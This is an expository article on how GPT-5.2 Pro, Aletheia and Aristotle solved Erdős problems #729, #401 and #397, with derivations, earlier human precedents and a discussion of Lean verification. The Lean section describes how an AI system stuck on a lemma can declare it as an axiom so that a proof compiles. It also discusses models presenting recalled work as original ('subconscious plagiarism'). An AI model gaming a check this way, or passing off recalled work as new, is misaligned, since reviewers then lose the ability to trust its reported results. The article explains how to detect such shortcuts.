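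With the sharper constant c₂ close to 1/2, one can calculate the threshold for a given C. If C = 3, primes from 19 onwards never appear in the denominator, because (p − 1)/log p exceeds 6 at p = 19, so it is enough to ignore the primes up to 17. The earlier upper bound, which applies to any triple, forces only 2, 3 and 5 to appear. If C = 10, it is enough to ignore the primes up to 89, while the bound forces those up to 37 to appear. The construction may therefore not give the smallest possible limit, but #729 requires only a finite one.

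At the prime 2, typical values of m cannot do much better. The number of carries in m + m in binary is the number of 1s in m, and for almost all m about half of the binary digits are 1s, so the surplus at 2 is at most about log m/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721 log m. Since ν₂(k!) is close to k, Sothanaphan shows that for any c above 0.721, almost every m leaves a factor of 2 in the denominator. The proof can still use these m because the problem allows small primes in the denominator.

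### The same triples settle #401

Problem #401 fixes the first r primes in advance and asks for gaps larger than f(r) log n, with f(r) tending to infinity. Let q be the next prime after those r, and set

c = c₂(q − 1)/log q.

The inequality above shows that no prime from q onwards appears in the denominator. Setting f(r) = c/2 ensures that k exceeds f(r) log n once m is large. As r grows, so does q, and f(r) goes to infinity. The prime number theorem implies that (q − 1)/log q is roughly r, so this f(r) grows roughly in proportion to r.

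The proof also requires that none of the first r primes appear in the denominator more than n = 2m times, because #401 supplies only that many extra factors of each. Since the surplus is never negative, each of these primes p appears at most ν_p(k!) times, which is less than k, and k is about c log m, far below 2m. In the example with 2,000-digit numbers, the denominator typically contains about 1,300 factors of 2 and 200 factors of 3, while more than 10^2000 of each are available.

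### Checking (16, 12, 8) through carries

The triple n = 16, a = 12, b = 8 belongs to the same family, with m = 8 and k = 4. The two binomial coefficients are C(16, 8) = 12,870 and C(12, 4) = 495. In the table below, the last column is the exponent of p in 16!/(12! · 8!), which is the surplus minus ν_p(4!):

| p | 8 in base p | Carries in 8 + 8 | ν_p(495) | Surplus | ν_p(4!) | Exponent in the fraction |
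|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the prime 7, every exponent is 0, because 8 is 11 in base 7, which doubles without a carry, and none of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is a multiple of 7. No prime above 13 divides C(16, 8) or C(12, 4), since any such prime is larger than 16.

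The surplus column has no negative numbers and gives the quotient 26 found earlier for #728. The last column gives the fraction 13/12 for #729.

The primes 11 and 13 are above 2k = 8. For 11, the relevant multiple is 11 = 8 + 3, so the last base-11 digit of 8 is 11 − 3 = 8, which is large enough to produce a carry. For 13, there is a carry, but none of the four numbers above 8 is a multiple of 13, so a factor of 13 remains in the numerator.

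At the prime 2, m = 8 doesn't satisfy the proof's condition of at least V carries. The highest power of 2 dividing any of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is 4, so V = 2, but 8 + 8 has only one carry in binary. The divisibility in #728 still holds because 4! cancels all three factors of 2 in 9 × 10 × 11 × 12. The condition is therefore sufficient for the divisibility but not necessary.

### How closely this matches GPT-5.2 Pro's proof

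GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #729 very probably used the same general method, since both *Problem #729* and Sothanaphan's introduction call it a modification of the argument for #728. But according to the appendix to his write-up, AI solved #729 and #401 autonomously, and people later noticed that modifications of his argument would also solve them, so the original proof may not have taken the same steps in detail.

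For #728, Sothanaphan lists where each of the fourteen lemmas in his written proof appears in the machine-checked proof, Erdos728b.lean, which is in Boris Alexeev's repository lean-proofs. Most of the steps correspond directly, but in one place the Lean proof counts remainders using an existing lemma about uniformity, while the written proof uses a more basic estimate.

Sothanaphan cites no Lean file for #729. He extracted Theorem 2 himself, and its proof in his write-up is a short sketch of what to change in the argument for #728. The credit to Aristotle on the problem's page suggests that a Lean proof of #729 exists, but the page gives neither the triples nor the constants. We therefore know only that Sothanaphan's reconstruction uses the inequality (p − 1)/log p ≥ c/c₂.

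The connection with #401 is slightly better documented. primereboot's copy of the #401 page describes Barreto and Leeham's proof as "essentially the same construction" as their solution to #729. The same triples also solve both problems in Sothanaphan's version. This evidence fits the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that Barreto and Leeham's construction started from n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k.

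## What problem #397 asks and the identity that answers it

Problem #397 asks whether the equation

C_{m₁} · C_{m₂} ⋯ = C_{n₁} · C_{n₂} ⋯

has only finitely many solutions when all the indices are distinct. Each side is a finite product of central binomial coefficients C_m = C(2m, m). The question comes from Erdős and Graham (1980), in *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*, the monograph that also contains #401.

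Without the word "distinct", the question would be trivial, because one could write the same coefficients on both sides. The condition also forbids using a coefficient twice on one side, which matters. The answer is "no", meaning that there are infinitely many solutions. Harvey instead reported the question as whether infinitely many solutions exist, to which the answer is "yes".

### Why such equalities might have seemed rare

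The first six central binomial coefficients are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. None of them is the product of two others, and Moser (1963) proved in *Notes on Number Theory V* that no central binomial coefficient C_n equals a product C_a · C_b with a and b positive integers.

To see why, suppose there is a solution with a ≥ b. There is a prime between n and 2n, and it divides C_n. It must then divide C_a or C_b, which is possible only if 2a > n. Now let r = n − a. The quotient

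C_n/C_a = (2a + 1)(2a + 2)⋯(2a + 2r)/((a + 1)(a + 2)⋯(a + r))²

has to equal C_b, so it must be an integer. A lemma about consecutive numbers shows that the numerator has a prime factor p greater than 2.2r. If p also divided some a + i in the denominator, then 2a + 2i would be the only multiple of p in the numerator. The denominator, being a square, would contain p twice as often as the numerator, and the quotient would not be an integer. So p does not divide the denominator, which means that it divides C_b, and hence 2b ≥ p > 2.2r.

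This makes C_b too large. Going from C_a to C_n takes r steps, each multiplying by less than 4, so C_n/C_a is less than 4^r. But a central binomial coefficient with index above 1.1r exceeds 4^r once r > 15. Moser handled smaller values of r separately.

The theorem still allows one central binomial coefficient to divide another. Moser pointed out that every C_m divides a later one, the coefficient with index C_m − 1. For example, C_2 = 6 divides C_5 = 252, but the quotient, 42, is not a central binomial coefficient.

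In *On Some Divisibility Properties of (2n choose n)*, Erdős (1964) proved that C_m does not divide C_n if n lies between m and 2m. He deduced that no central binomial coefficient is a product of smaller ones, even with repetitions. So in any solution of #397, each side must contain at least two coefficients.

In the same note Erdős observed that equalities are easy to find if one may raise the coefficients to powers. One way to see this is to count primes. The five numbers C_1 to C_5 have only the prime factors 2, 3, 5 and 7. With more numbers than primes, linear algebra on the exponents guarantees a relation, and here it is

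20 · 252 = 2 · 6² · 70 = 5,040.

The number of coefficients up to C_n exceeds the number of primes up to 2n by a margin that grows with n, so there are infinitely many such relations. But the method doesn't control the exponents, and the 6² above breaks the rule in #397. Erdős wrote that he did not know whether the equation had any solution with all exponents equal to 1. By 1980 the question was whether there are only finitely many such solutions.

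Allen (2026), in *Solvability of (2k choose k) = (2a choose a)(x+2b choose b)*, studied a close relative of Moser's equation, replacing one of its two factors with a more general binomial coefficient and requiring k = a + b. For positive k, x and b, this equation has solutions only when x = a = 1, as in 20 = 2 · 10.

### What a solution has to look like

Large primes restrict the possible solutions of #397. Let N be the largest index in a solution, and let M be the largest index on the other side. Every prime between N and 2N divides C_N, so it must divide a coefficient on the other side. No coefficient there has a prime factor above 2M. So no prime lies between 2M and 2N, and M must be close to N.

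The simplest way to arrange this is to take neighbours, C_c on one side and C_{c+1} on the other, with 2c + 1 not prime. Almost all of their factors then cancel. What remains is the step ratio

C_{c+1}/C_c = 2(2c + 1)/(c + 1) = 4 − 2/(c + 1),

which is a simple fraction slightly below 4. A few much smaller coefficients then have to produce the same fraction.

### The identity and where c comes from

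The solution that primereboot's *Problem #397* credits to Somani, "using ChatGPT", has this form. For every whole number a ≥ 2, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

C_a · C_{2a+2} · C_c = C_{a+1} · C_{2a} · C_{c+1}.

To prove it, move the two large coefficients to one side and the four smaller ones to the other. The identity becomes

(C_{2a+2}/C_{2a})/(C_{a+1}/C_a) = C_{c+1}/C_c.

The left side compares two steps starting at 2a with one step starting at a. By the step ratio, the two steps give

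C_{2a+2}/C_{2a} = [2(4a + 1)/(2a + 1)] · [2(4a + 3)/(2a + 2)] = 2(4a + 1)(4a + 3)/((2a + 1)(a + 1)),

and the single step gives

C_{a+1}/C_a = 2(2a + 1)/(a + 1).

When we divide the first by the second, the factors 2 and a + 1 cancel, leaving

(4a + 1)(4a + 3)/(2a + 1)².

The numerator is (4a + 2)² − 1, and (4a + 2)² is 4(2a + 1)², so the fraction equals

4 − 1/(2a + 1)².

The right side of the identity is 4 − 2/(c + 1). The two sides are equal exactly when

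c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)²,

which gives c = 8a² + 8a + 1. The odd-looking formula for c is therefore the only one that works with these four smaller coefficients. It always gives a whole number, which proves the identity for every a.

The calculation also shows why c is so much larger than a. Each step multiplies by slightly less than 4. The two steps from 2a together have a relative shortfall of about 1/(2a), as does the single step from a. Division nearly cancels these shortfalls, leaving one of order 1/a². A single step comes that close to 4 only when its index is of order a², so c must be that large.

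The prime condition holds as well, because 2c + 1 = (4a + 1)(4a + 3) is never prime for a ≥ 1.

This derivation explains the identity, but GPT-5.2 Pro may have reached it another way, for instance by finding a few numerical solutions first and then guessing the pattern. Neither primereboot's copy of the problem's page nor Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, which states the problem for use in Lean, includes a transcript of Somani's session.

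The proof that Feng and colleagues print also doesn't explain why anyone would try 8a² + 8a + 1. It comes from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics research agent, which had found the same identity earlier, with k = a + 1 in place of a. The proof is complete, but it starts with the formula for c already given, then substitutes four values into the step ratio and cancels everything down to 1.

### The case a = 2

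For a = 2 the formula gives c = 32 + 16 + 1 = 49, and the identity becomes

C_2 · C_6 · C_49 = C_3 · C_4 · C_50.

With the small coefficients written out, this is

6 · 924 · C_49 = 20 · 70 · C_50.

Both sides are 33-digit numbers, but their equality can be checked without computing them. The small coefficients give 5,544/1,400 = 3.96, and the step ratio gives C_50/C_49 = 2 · 99/50 = 3.96. In lowest terms both are 99/25, or (9 · 11)/5², which matches the general formula.

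The next table gives the indices for small values of a:

| a | Indices on the left | Indices on the right | C_{c+1}/C_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 17 | 2, 2, 18 | 35/9 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 49 | 3, 4, 50 | 99/25 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 97 | 4, 6, 98 | 195/49 |
| 4 | 4, 10, 161 | 5, 8, 162 | 323/81 |

The equality in the first row is true, since 2 · 70 · C_17 = 6 · 6 · C_18. It doesn't count as a solution because a + 1 and 2a are both 2, so C_2 appears twice on the right. It is one of the relations with an exponent above 1 that Erdős already knew how to produce.

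For a ≥ 2 this cannot happen, because then

a < a + 1 < 2a < 2a + 2 < c < c + 1.

Only the inequality a + 1 < 2a requires a ≥ 2, so all six indices are distinct for every a ≥ 2. The smallest index is a, so different values of a give different solutions. There are therefore infinitely many solutions, and the answer to #397 is no.

### Other solutions

The identity has three coefficients on each side, and the indices on each side add up to 3a + c + 2. When the index sums are equal, two coefficients on each side would not have been enough. *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients* (Yang, Togbé and Wu, 2013) constructs infinitely many equal products of the scaled coefficients C_n/4^n, and cites a 1990 theorem by Bang and Fuglede that two products of two such coefficients are equal only if they contain the same pair. The powers of 4 cancel when the index sums are equal,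 so the theorem also applies to the unscaled coefficients.

Longer solutions follow easily from the identity. If we multiply the version for a by the version for a + 1, then C_{a+1} and C_{2a+2} appear on both sides and cancel. For a = 3 this leaves

C_3 · C_10 · C_97 · C_161 = C_5 · C_6 · C_98 · C_162,

with four coefficients on each side and no repeated index. (Starting from a = 2 would give C_4 twice.) One can continue with a + 2, a + 3 and so on, gaining one coefficient on each side every time.

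The forum user SharkyKesa posted further families of solutions in the comments on the problem's page. The Google DeepMind and primereboot pages mention these families without giving the formulas, so it is unclear whether they are variations of this kind or use a different idea. Both pages also mention an alternative construction that Elkies gave in reply to an earlier question on MathOverflow.

### An explicit identity and a counting argument

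The counting argument in Sothanaphan's write-up of #728, which can be extended to #729, proves that suitable values of m exist without giving a specific triple that works. To check the proof, a reader has to follow a series of estimates and make sure that they all hold for large enough numbers.

Every a ≥ 2 gives an explicit solution to #397. The general proof takes a few lines of school algebra, and the case a = 2 can be checked on a pocket calculator. Unlike the proof of #728, the general proof doesn't need valuations or carries. Comparing the exponents of all 25 primes below 100 on the two sides would also verify the case a = 2, but the step ratio makes this unnecessary.

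Most of the difficulty of #397 therefore lies in finding the right four small coefficients. Once someone thinks of comparing two steps at 2a with one step at a, the value of c follows. This fits Feng and colleagues' description of the identity as a "(simple) counterexample" to the idea that there are finitely many solutions.

The counting argument shows that almost every m works, while the identity gives only a sparse family of solutions, because c grows like 8a². Only 352 solutions in this family have all their indices up to one million, and up to a large N there are about √(N/8). The identity does not determine how many solutions exist outside the family, but solving #397 does not require knowing that.

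## Earlier human and AI work found after the announcements

The answer to #397 had been in print since 2013, in an article that does not mention Erdős's question. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had also found Somani's identity a month before he did, and a 2012 olympiad problem requires nearly the same mathematics. Nobody has reported an earlier solution to #729, but Pomerance had used the same method on a closely related question in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015).

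### An olympiad problem with 2012 in place of 1

China chooses its olympiad team through a series of selection tests. yunxiu and littletush (2019), in *China Team Selection Test 2012*, collected that year's problems on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The third problem of the first day asks for a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of finite sets A and B of positive integers, with no common member, such that

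(product of C_i for i in A)/(product of C_j for j in B) = 2012.

A and B are disjoint sets, so no index appears twice, as #397 also requires. The two problems differ only in the number on the right, which is 1 in #397 and the year of the test here.

The identity for #397 makes the test problem easy. Since 2012 = 4 · 503, one can look for a step ratio that contains 503, and the step from 251 to 252 does:

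C_252/C_251 = 2 · 503/252.

The denominator happens to be C_5, so

C_1 · C_5 · C_252/C_251 = 2 · 252 · (2 · 503/252) = 2012.

That is one solution, with A = {1, 5, 252} and B = {251}. Writing the identity as a quotient equal to 1 and multiplying by it gives another solution for every a ≥ 253, and so infinitely many. The six new indices are all larger than 252, so they differ from the old ones.

Going from the test problem to #397 takes more care. Suppose (A, B) and (A′, B′) are two solutions. Dividing one by the other removes the 2012 and leaves an equality between two products, with the coefficients indexed by A and B′ on one side and those indexed by B and A′ on the other. Any index shared by A and A′ cancels, as does any shared by B and B′. But an index in both A and B′ would appear twice on the same side, which #397 forbids. The statement of the test problem alone doesn't rule this out.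 A family like the one above does, because the second value of a can be chosen large enough that all its indices exceed those of the first.

Feng and colleagues call the AI solution "essentially identical" to the test question. This is fair for the mathematics, but the two problem statements differ. They compare the solution with the question, not with a published answer, and yunxiu and littletush's collection gives the problems without solutions. So it is unclear whether anyone wrote down 8a² + 8a + 1 in 2012. In a footnote, Feng and colleagues mention with some amusement that one poster on Art of Problem Solving found the problem "too easy".

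### An infinite family in a 2013 article

Yang and colleagues found equal products of the "normalized" coefficients μ_n = C_n/4ⁿ. These also solve #397 only if the indices on both sides have the same sum, because otherwise the powers of 4 don't cancel. If the sums differ by 1, for example, one product of ordinary coefficients is four times the other.

In every solution that their theorem about three coefficients on each side covers, two indices go down by 1 and one goes up by 1, so the sums always differ by 1. For example,

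μ_4 · μ_5 · μ_10 = μ_3 · μ_6 · μ_11,

but for the ordinary coefficients the right side is 13,036,383,360 and the left side is a quarter of that. So this theorem, taken alone, does not answer #397.

To get four coefficients on each side, Yang and colleagues take two of these three-term solutions that have a pair of neighbouring indices in common. They divide one by the other and the common pair cancels. The unwanted factor of 4 cancels as well, although they have no reason to remark on it. In ordinary coefficients, one of the families they print becomes

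C_{60k−3} · C_{70k−2} · C_{84k−3} · C_{105k−4} = C_{60k−2} · C_{70k−3} · C_{84k−4} · C_{105k−3}

for every k ≥ 1. The indices on each side add up to 319k − 12.

The step ratio confirms it. Move the coefficients around so that each one stands over its neighbour. On one side this gives

(C_{70k−2}/C_{70k−3}) · (C_{84k−3}/C_{84k−4}) = [5(28k − 1)/(35k − 1)] · [14(24k − 1)/(3(28k − 1))],

and on the other

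(C_{60k−2}/C_{60k−3}) · (C_{105k−3}/C_{105k−4}) = [5(24k − 1)/(30k − 1)] · [14(30k − 1)/(3(35k − 1))].

Both products simplify to 70(24k − 1)/(3(35k − 1)). The eight indices are distinct for every k, and the first case is

C_57 · C_68 · C_81 · C_101 = C_58 · C_67 · C_80 · C_102.

This is a complete negative answer to #397, apart from the one-line conversion from μ_n to C_n. The article doesn't include that conversion, which doesn't work for every example there. It fails for Yang and colleagues' next example, which has five coefficients on each side, because the index sums again differ by 1.

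The setting may explain why people who searched for Erdős's problem missed this work. Yang and colleagues were studying averages of the numbers μ_n, which also come up in potential theory, and following up open problems that Horst Alzer and Bent Fuglede posed in 2005. One was to find all equalities with three coefficients on each side. The identity from Somani's chat is such an equality because its index sums balance, which also puts it outside the three-term family of 2013.

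### Elkies's construction

Someone had also asked about #397's equation on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, replied with a construction that produces solutions using a different method from Somani's. According to remarks that Google DeepMind reproduces with its Lean statement of the problem, it is not yet clear whether the construction gives infinitely many solutions, although Bloom believes it can.

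In 1964, Erdős did not know whether any solutions existed, so even one would have answered what he wrote then. It would not answer the 1980 question, which is the one Bloom's site lists. Elkies's reply is a weaker precedent than the 2013 article unless somebody works out the infinite version. Google DeepMind's remarks do not mention Yang and colleagues.

### Aletheia's solution of December 2025

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then open on Bloom's site between 2 and 9 December 2025. For #397 it produced two sets of indices for every k ≥ 3,

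{k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1},

with a proof that the corresponding products are equal. To compare this with Somani's identity, put k = a + 1. Then 8k² − 8k = 8k(k − 1) = 8a² + 8a, which is c − 1. The first set becomes {a + 1, 2a, c + 1} and the second {a, 2a + 2, c}. These are the right and left sides of Somani's identity, and the condition k ≥ 3 becomes a ≥ 2.

Somani couldn't have taken the solution from Google DeepMind, because the team held back its results until the end of January while it searched the literature. Feng and colleagues write that they can prove the date of their solution from internal logs but are "content to cede priority". They conclude that solving an open Erdős problem can be almost trivial, depending on the problem.

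Two systems from different companies produced the same family, which is curious because Yang and colleagues found a different one. The identity may be the easiest to find, since three coefficients on each side is the minimum when the index sums are balanced. But both models' training data may also have included the identity or a solution of the 2012 problem. Either possibility would explain why the systems agree.

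### Pomerance's theorem of 2015

The precedent for #729 is different. Carl Pomerance, of Dartmouth College, started from the fact that n + 1 always divides C(2n, n), with the n-th Catalan number as the quotient. He asked whether n + k always divides C(2n, n) for any other k.

The answer is no. If k ≥ 2, take a prime p that divides k and let n = p^j − k for a large j. In base p, n has at most j digits and the last one is 0, so adding n to itself gives at most j − 1 carries. But n + k = p^j, which divides C(2n, n) only if there are at least j carries. For example, if k = 2 and n = 6, then n + k = 8 does not divide C(12, 6) = 924.

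Such failures are rare, however. Pomerance proved that for each fixed k ≥ 1, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. His proof follows the same plan as the later proof of #729. It uses a digit argument for primes from 2k upwards and counts the exceptions for smaller primes.

He then remarks that it is "not difficult" to extend the proof to the whole product (n + 1)(n + 2)⋯(n + k), and that k may grow with n if it grows slowly enough. If we write m for his n, dividing C(2m, m) by this product gives the fraction in #729 with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. His remark therefore already implies that this fraction is an integer for almost all m when k grows slowly enough. The article cites the 1975 paper in which Erdős and his co-authors posed #728 and #729, but for a different result.

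According to Sothanaphan, the proof of #728 adds to this a gap k that grows like log n and a divisor that is the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) instead of the single number n + k. The logarithmic gap also had a precedent, since the published solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem show that, for a small enough constant c, the product (n + 1)⋯(n + k) with k = c log n divides C(2n, n) for almost all n.

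The missing step for #729 was to let C be arbitrarily large and give up the small primes in exchange. Given the carry counts, this only requires comparing 1/log p with 1/(p − 1). Sothanaphan also points out that much recent work on C(2n, n) goes in the opposite direction. For example, Bloom and Ernie Croot had constructed numbers with mostly small digits in several bases at once, which therefore produce few carries.

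### Pomerance's note of January 2026

On 11 January, the day after the solution of #729, Pomerance replied to a query from the forum. According to Sothanaphan, Pomerance wrote that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his 2015 argument, using a lemma that the proof of #728 also uses. He then wrote up the extension in the short note whose ranges for the gap appear above. In it, he shows that for almost all m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)⋯(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to η log m, where η is any constant below 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721, and C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)).

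The result for C(m + k, k) settles #728. Pomerance also notes that its range cannot extend as far as any fixed power of m.

The result for the product does not settle #729, because it covers only gaps below 0.721 log m, where the question is trivial. The limit comes from the prime 2, and the proof leaves much more room at larger primes. For p > 3, Pomerance shows that m + m usually has at least 0.39 log m/log p carries. If k = c log m and m is large, this is enough to keep p out of the denominator whenever

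(p − 1)/log p > c/0.39.

This is the inequality from the proof of #729 with a different constant. For c = 3 it holds from the prime 29 onwards, compared with 19 for the best constant. Covering c > 1 would require widening the ranges in two of his lemmas, which is routine. The note doesn't take this step and came after the AI solution, so it isn't an earlier solution, but it is good evidence that an expert could have solved #729 with existing tools.

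Feng and colleagues report that Barreto "stresses that the arguments" in the AI proofs "closely follow prior human arguments". They add that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to #401, #728 and #729 appear to be inspired by Pomerance's work; the evidence for this is the resemblance between the proofs. They also say that its solution to #205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the problem's page.

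### "Subconscious plagiarism"

A language model can repeat something from its training data without citing it or giving any sign that it is repeating. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They checked for it in the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for #397 and two other problems whose solutions later turned up in the literature.

The team could check the logs for copying during the run, such as Aletheia opening a page with the solution or quoting it. For #659, a problem about distances between points, they confirmed that Aletheia had not accessed a 2014 blog post with essentially the same result. They also concluded that the model had not taken its solution to #397 directly from the literature.

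The logs don't show what the model learned in training. Its training data may have included the solution or an intermediate source that drew on it. Problem #1089, which is also about distances, shows that a clean log is weak evidence of originality. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed the question. Aletheia never accessed that paper during the run, but the paper's sequel, which has almost the same bibliographic details, appears repeatedly in its log. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of subconscious plagiarism, although it still counts as an "independent rediscovery" by their own definition.

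GPT-5.2 Pro may have already seen the 2012 problem when it produced Somani's solution. A formal proof cannot rule this out, because Lean checks whether an argument is correct, not where it came from. The team's check of Aletheia's logs gives no information about GPT-5.2 Pro, which is a different model with different training data.

The worry that GPT-5.2 Pro recalled earlier work matters more for #397 than for #729. If it recalled the identity used for #397, it recalled the entire solution, since the rest is routine algebra. If it learned the carry argument for #729 from Pomerance's article, it still had to apply the argument to a question the article does not discuss. Mathematicians often adapt published arguments in this way, and they cite the source.

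Feng and colleagues suspect that many more precedents exist. They find it "highly plausible" that years ago people also discovered the AI solutions that have no known source, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed too minor. Nobody can rule this out for #729. An earlier solution might not mention Erdős or factorials, just as the 2013 article on "normalized" coefficients does not mention #397.

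## How the proofs were checked

A Lean check establishes that every step of a proof is valid. It doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the problem on Bloom's site, that the problem is the one Erdős had in mind, or that the AI systems worked without mathematical help from people. People have to judge those three things, and the evidence differs between #729 and #397:

| Question | #729 | #397 |
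|---|---|---|
| Is every step valid? | Lean checked a proof that Aristotle wrote; a separate written proof reaches the same answer | Lean checked a proof that Aristotle wrote; a few lines of algebra also suffice |
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | Someone has to read the Lean statement | Readers can compare the identity with the question directly |
| Is it the question Erdős meant? | Very probably, going by the 1975 paper and the later #401 | Yes, on any reasonable reading of "distinct" |
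| Did the AI work without human mathematical help? | Participants say so, without giving the prompts | Somani says so |

### What a Lean check guarantees

Aristotle is an AI system and can make mistakes, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, contains no AI. In the Hacker News discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic wrote that Aristotle has a good chance of translating a correct English proof into Lean. The employee added that the finished Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

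Lean checked the formal proof, but not the prose argument that guided it. Aristotle repaired small errors in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728 and may have done the same for #729.

A file can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. For example, Lean lets a file declare any statement as an axiom and use it without proof, so an AI system that is stuck on a lemma can assume it. One false axiom is enough to prove anything, including 0 = 1. The keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, also lets a file compile, although Lean prints a warning.

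Added axioms are easy to find with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof needs at most three standard axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (a rule for forming quotients). Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

The other loophole is a misstated theorem, which no command detects because Lean has nothing to compare the statement with. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures written in Lean, carries a warning that formalising statements without proofs is inherently difficult. Someone working on a proof often notices a wrong definition because the problem becomes too easy, but a statement without a proof hasn't been tested in this way.

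### The Lean statement of #728 in words

The theorem that Google DeepMind lists for #728 is short enough to read in full. In slightly abbreviated notation, its parts are:

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0` | For every sufficiently small positive real number ε, |
| `∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > C` | for every positive C and every C′ greater than C, |
| `∃ a b n : ℕ` | there are natural numbers a, b and n such that |
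| `0 < n` | n is positive, |
| `ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b` | a and b are both greater than εn, |
| `a! * b! ∣ n! * (a + b - n)!` | a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, |
| `a + b > n + C * log n` | the gap is greater than C log n, and |
| `a + b < n + C' * log n` | the gap is less than C′ log n. |

The symbol `∀ᶠ` means "for all values close enough to the limit". Here it requires some ε₀ > 0 such that the rest of the statement holds for every ε between 0 and ε₀. Since ε comes before C and C′, the same ε₀ must work for every pair of constants.

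The statement requires only one triple for each choice of C and C′, but this implies the infinitely many triples Erdős asked for. For example, the range between C = 1 and C′ = 2 can be divided into smaller windows: 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 1.75, 1.75 to 1.875 and so on. The theorem gives a triple for each window, and these triples are all different because (a + b − n)/log n falls in a different window each time. For any given n, only finitely many pairs a, b satisfy a + b < n + 2 log n, so the triples must include infinitely many values of n.

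The upper bound on the gap also handles the trivial solutions. Their gaps grow at least in proportion to n, so for a fixed ε there are too few of them to fill all the windows.

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a + b were less than n, the factor (a + b − n)! would be 0! = 1, and the theorem would address a different question. The lower bound on the gap excludes this case. The condition `0 < n` is unnecessary. Lean defines log 0 as 0, so for n = 0 the last two lines would require a + b to be both greater than and less than 0.

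### What the statements of #729 and #397 need

A faithful statement of #729 is that for every C > 0 there is a limit P such that infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy a + b > n + C log n and have no prime above P in the denominator of n!/(a! b!). P must be chosen before the triple. Otherwise, one could choose P larger than every prime in that triple's denominator, and a = b = n would work for every large n.

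Division is another trap. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 16!/(12! · 8!) comes out as 1 instead of 13/12. A statement of #729 that used this kind of division would have no denominators to restrict, and a = b = n would again be a solution. A correct version has to use rational numbers or avoid fractions, for example by requiring

ν_p(a!) + ν_p(b!) ≤ ν_p(n!) for every prime p > P.

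Aigazine reports that a record of AI results marked #729 as "Full solution (Lean)". That label is evidence that a Lean proof exists, but it doesn't show how the theorem is worded. An error in the Lean statement would affect the credit for the solution but not the answer, because Sothanaphan's general theorem gives the same answer. His proof is only a sketch, but a similar carry estimate in Pomerance's note supports it. Pomerance thanks four people, including Tao and Sothanaphan, for comments and for pointing out errors.

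A faithful statement of #397 is that there are infinitely many pairs of finite sets A and B of positive integers, with no common member, for which the product of C_i over A equals the product of C_j over B. Using lists instead of sets would allow repeated coefficients, and the relations Erdős already had in 1964 would then settle the statement. Allowing the index 0, however, would be harmless. Since C_0 = 1, one could add 0 to either side of a solution, but this would at most triple the number of solutions, which cannot make a finite number infinite.

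*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes #397 among the GPT-5.2 Pro proofs that Aristotle formalised. The Lean proof adds little certainty, because the identity is easy to verify by hand.

### Whether Erdős meant these questions

In November 2025, Aristotle had already solved an easier version of #124 by itself. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked people to check that the formal statement was right and that nobody had solved the problem before. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in two problem collections from 1997. But an earlier paper, which Erdős wrote with three others, had a harder version, which the AI proof did not appear to address. Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, though he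 called this speculation.

Feng and colleagues graded 200 of Aletheia's candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the intended question. The statement of #75 was copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but the paper's formulation was flawed, and he had stated the problem correctly elsewhere. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot help when the stated problem differs from the intended one.

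The risk is much smaller for #729. The solution tests exactly the suspicion about small primes that led Erdős and his co-authors to ask the question, and essentially the same construction solves the more precise problem #401. The main uncertainty is their bracketed question about all sufficiently large n, which the solution does not address.

In #397, "distinct" could mean that no index appears twice anywhere, or only that the two sides have no index in common. The identity satisfies the stricter reading, so it resolves the problem under both.

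### What Tao confirmed

Tao's published verdict concerns #728. He wrote on Mastodon that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after "some feedback from an initial attempt". He judged that the proof answered the problem in the intended spirit, as the website's community had reconstructed it. He also said that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature, although similar results were.

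For #397, Harvey writes that Tao "accepted" the proof. Delante's *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026), an article on a marketing agency's blog, goes further, saying that Tao "officially confirmed" it. The article doesn't quote Tao on the proof, and its screenshot is from a post by Somani. It also wrongly presents the argument for #397 as new to the literature.

The reports that Tao "accepted" the solution are plausible, because he could have checked the identity in a few minutes. But "accepted" may mean that he verified the algebra, or only that he added the result to the wiki. Primereboot's and Google DeepMind's copies of the problem's page credit Somani and don't mention Tao.

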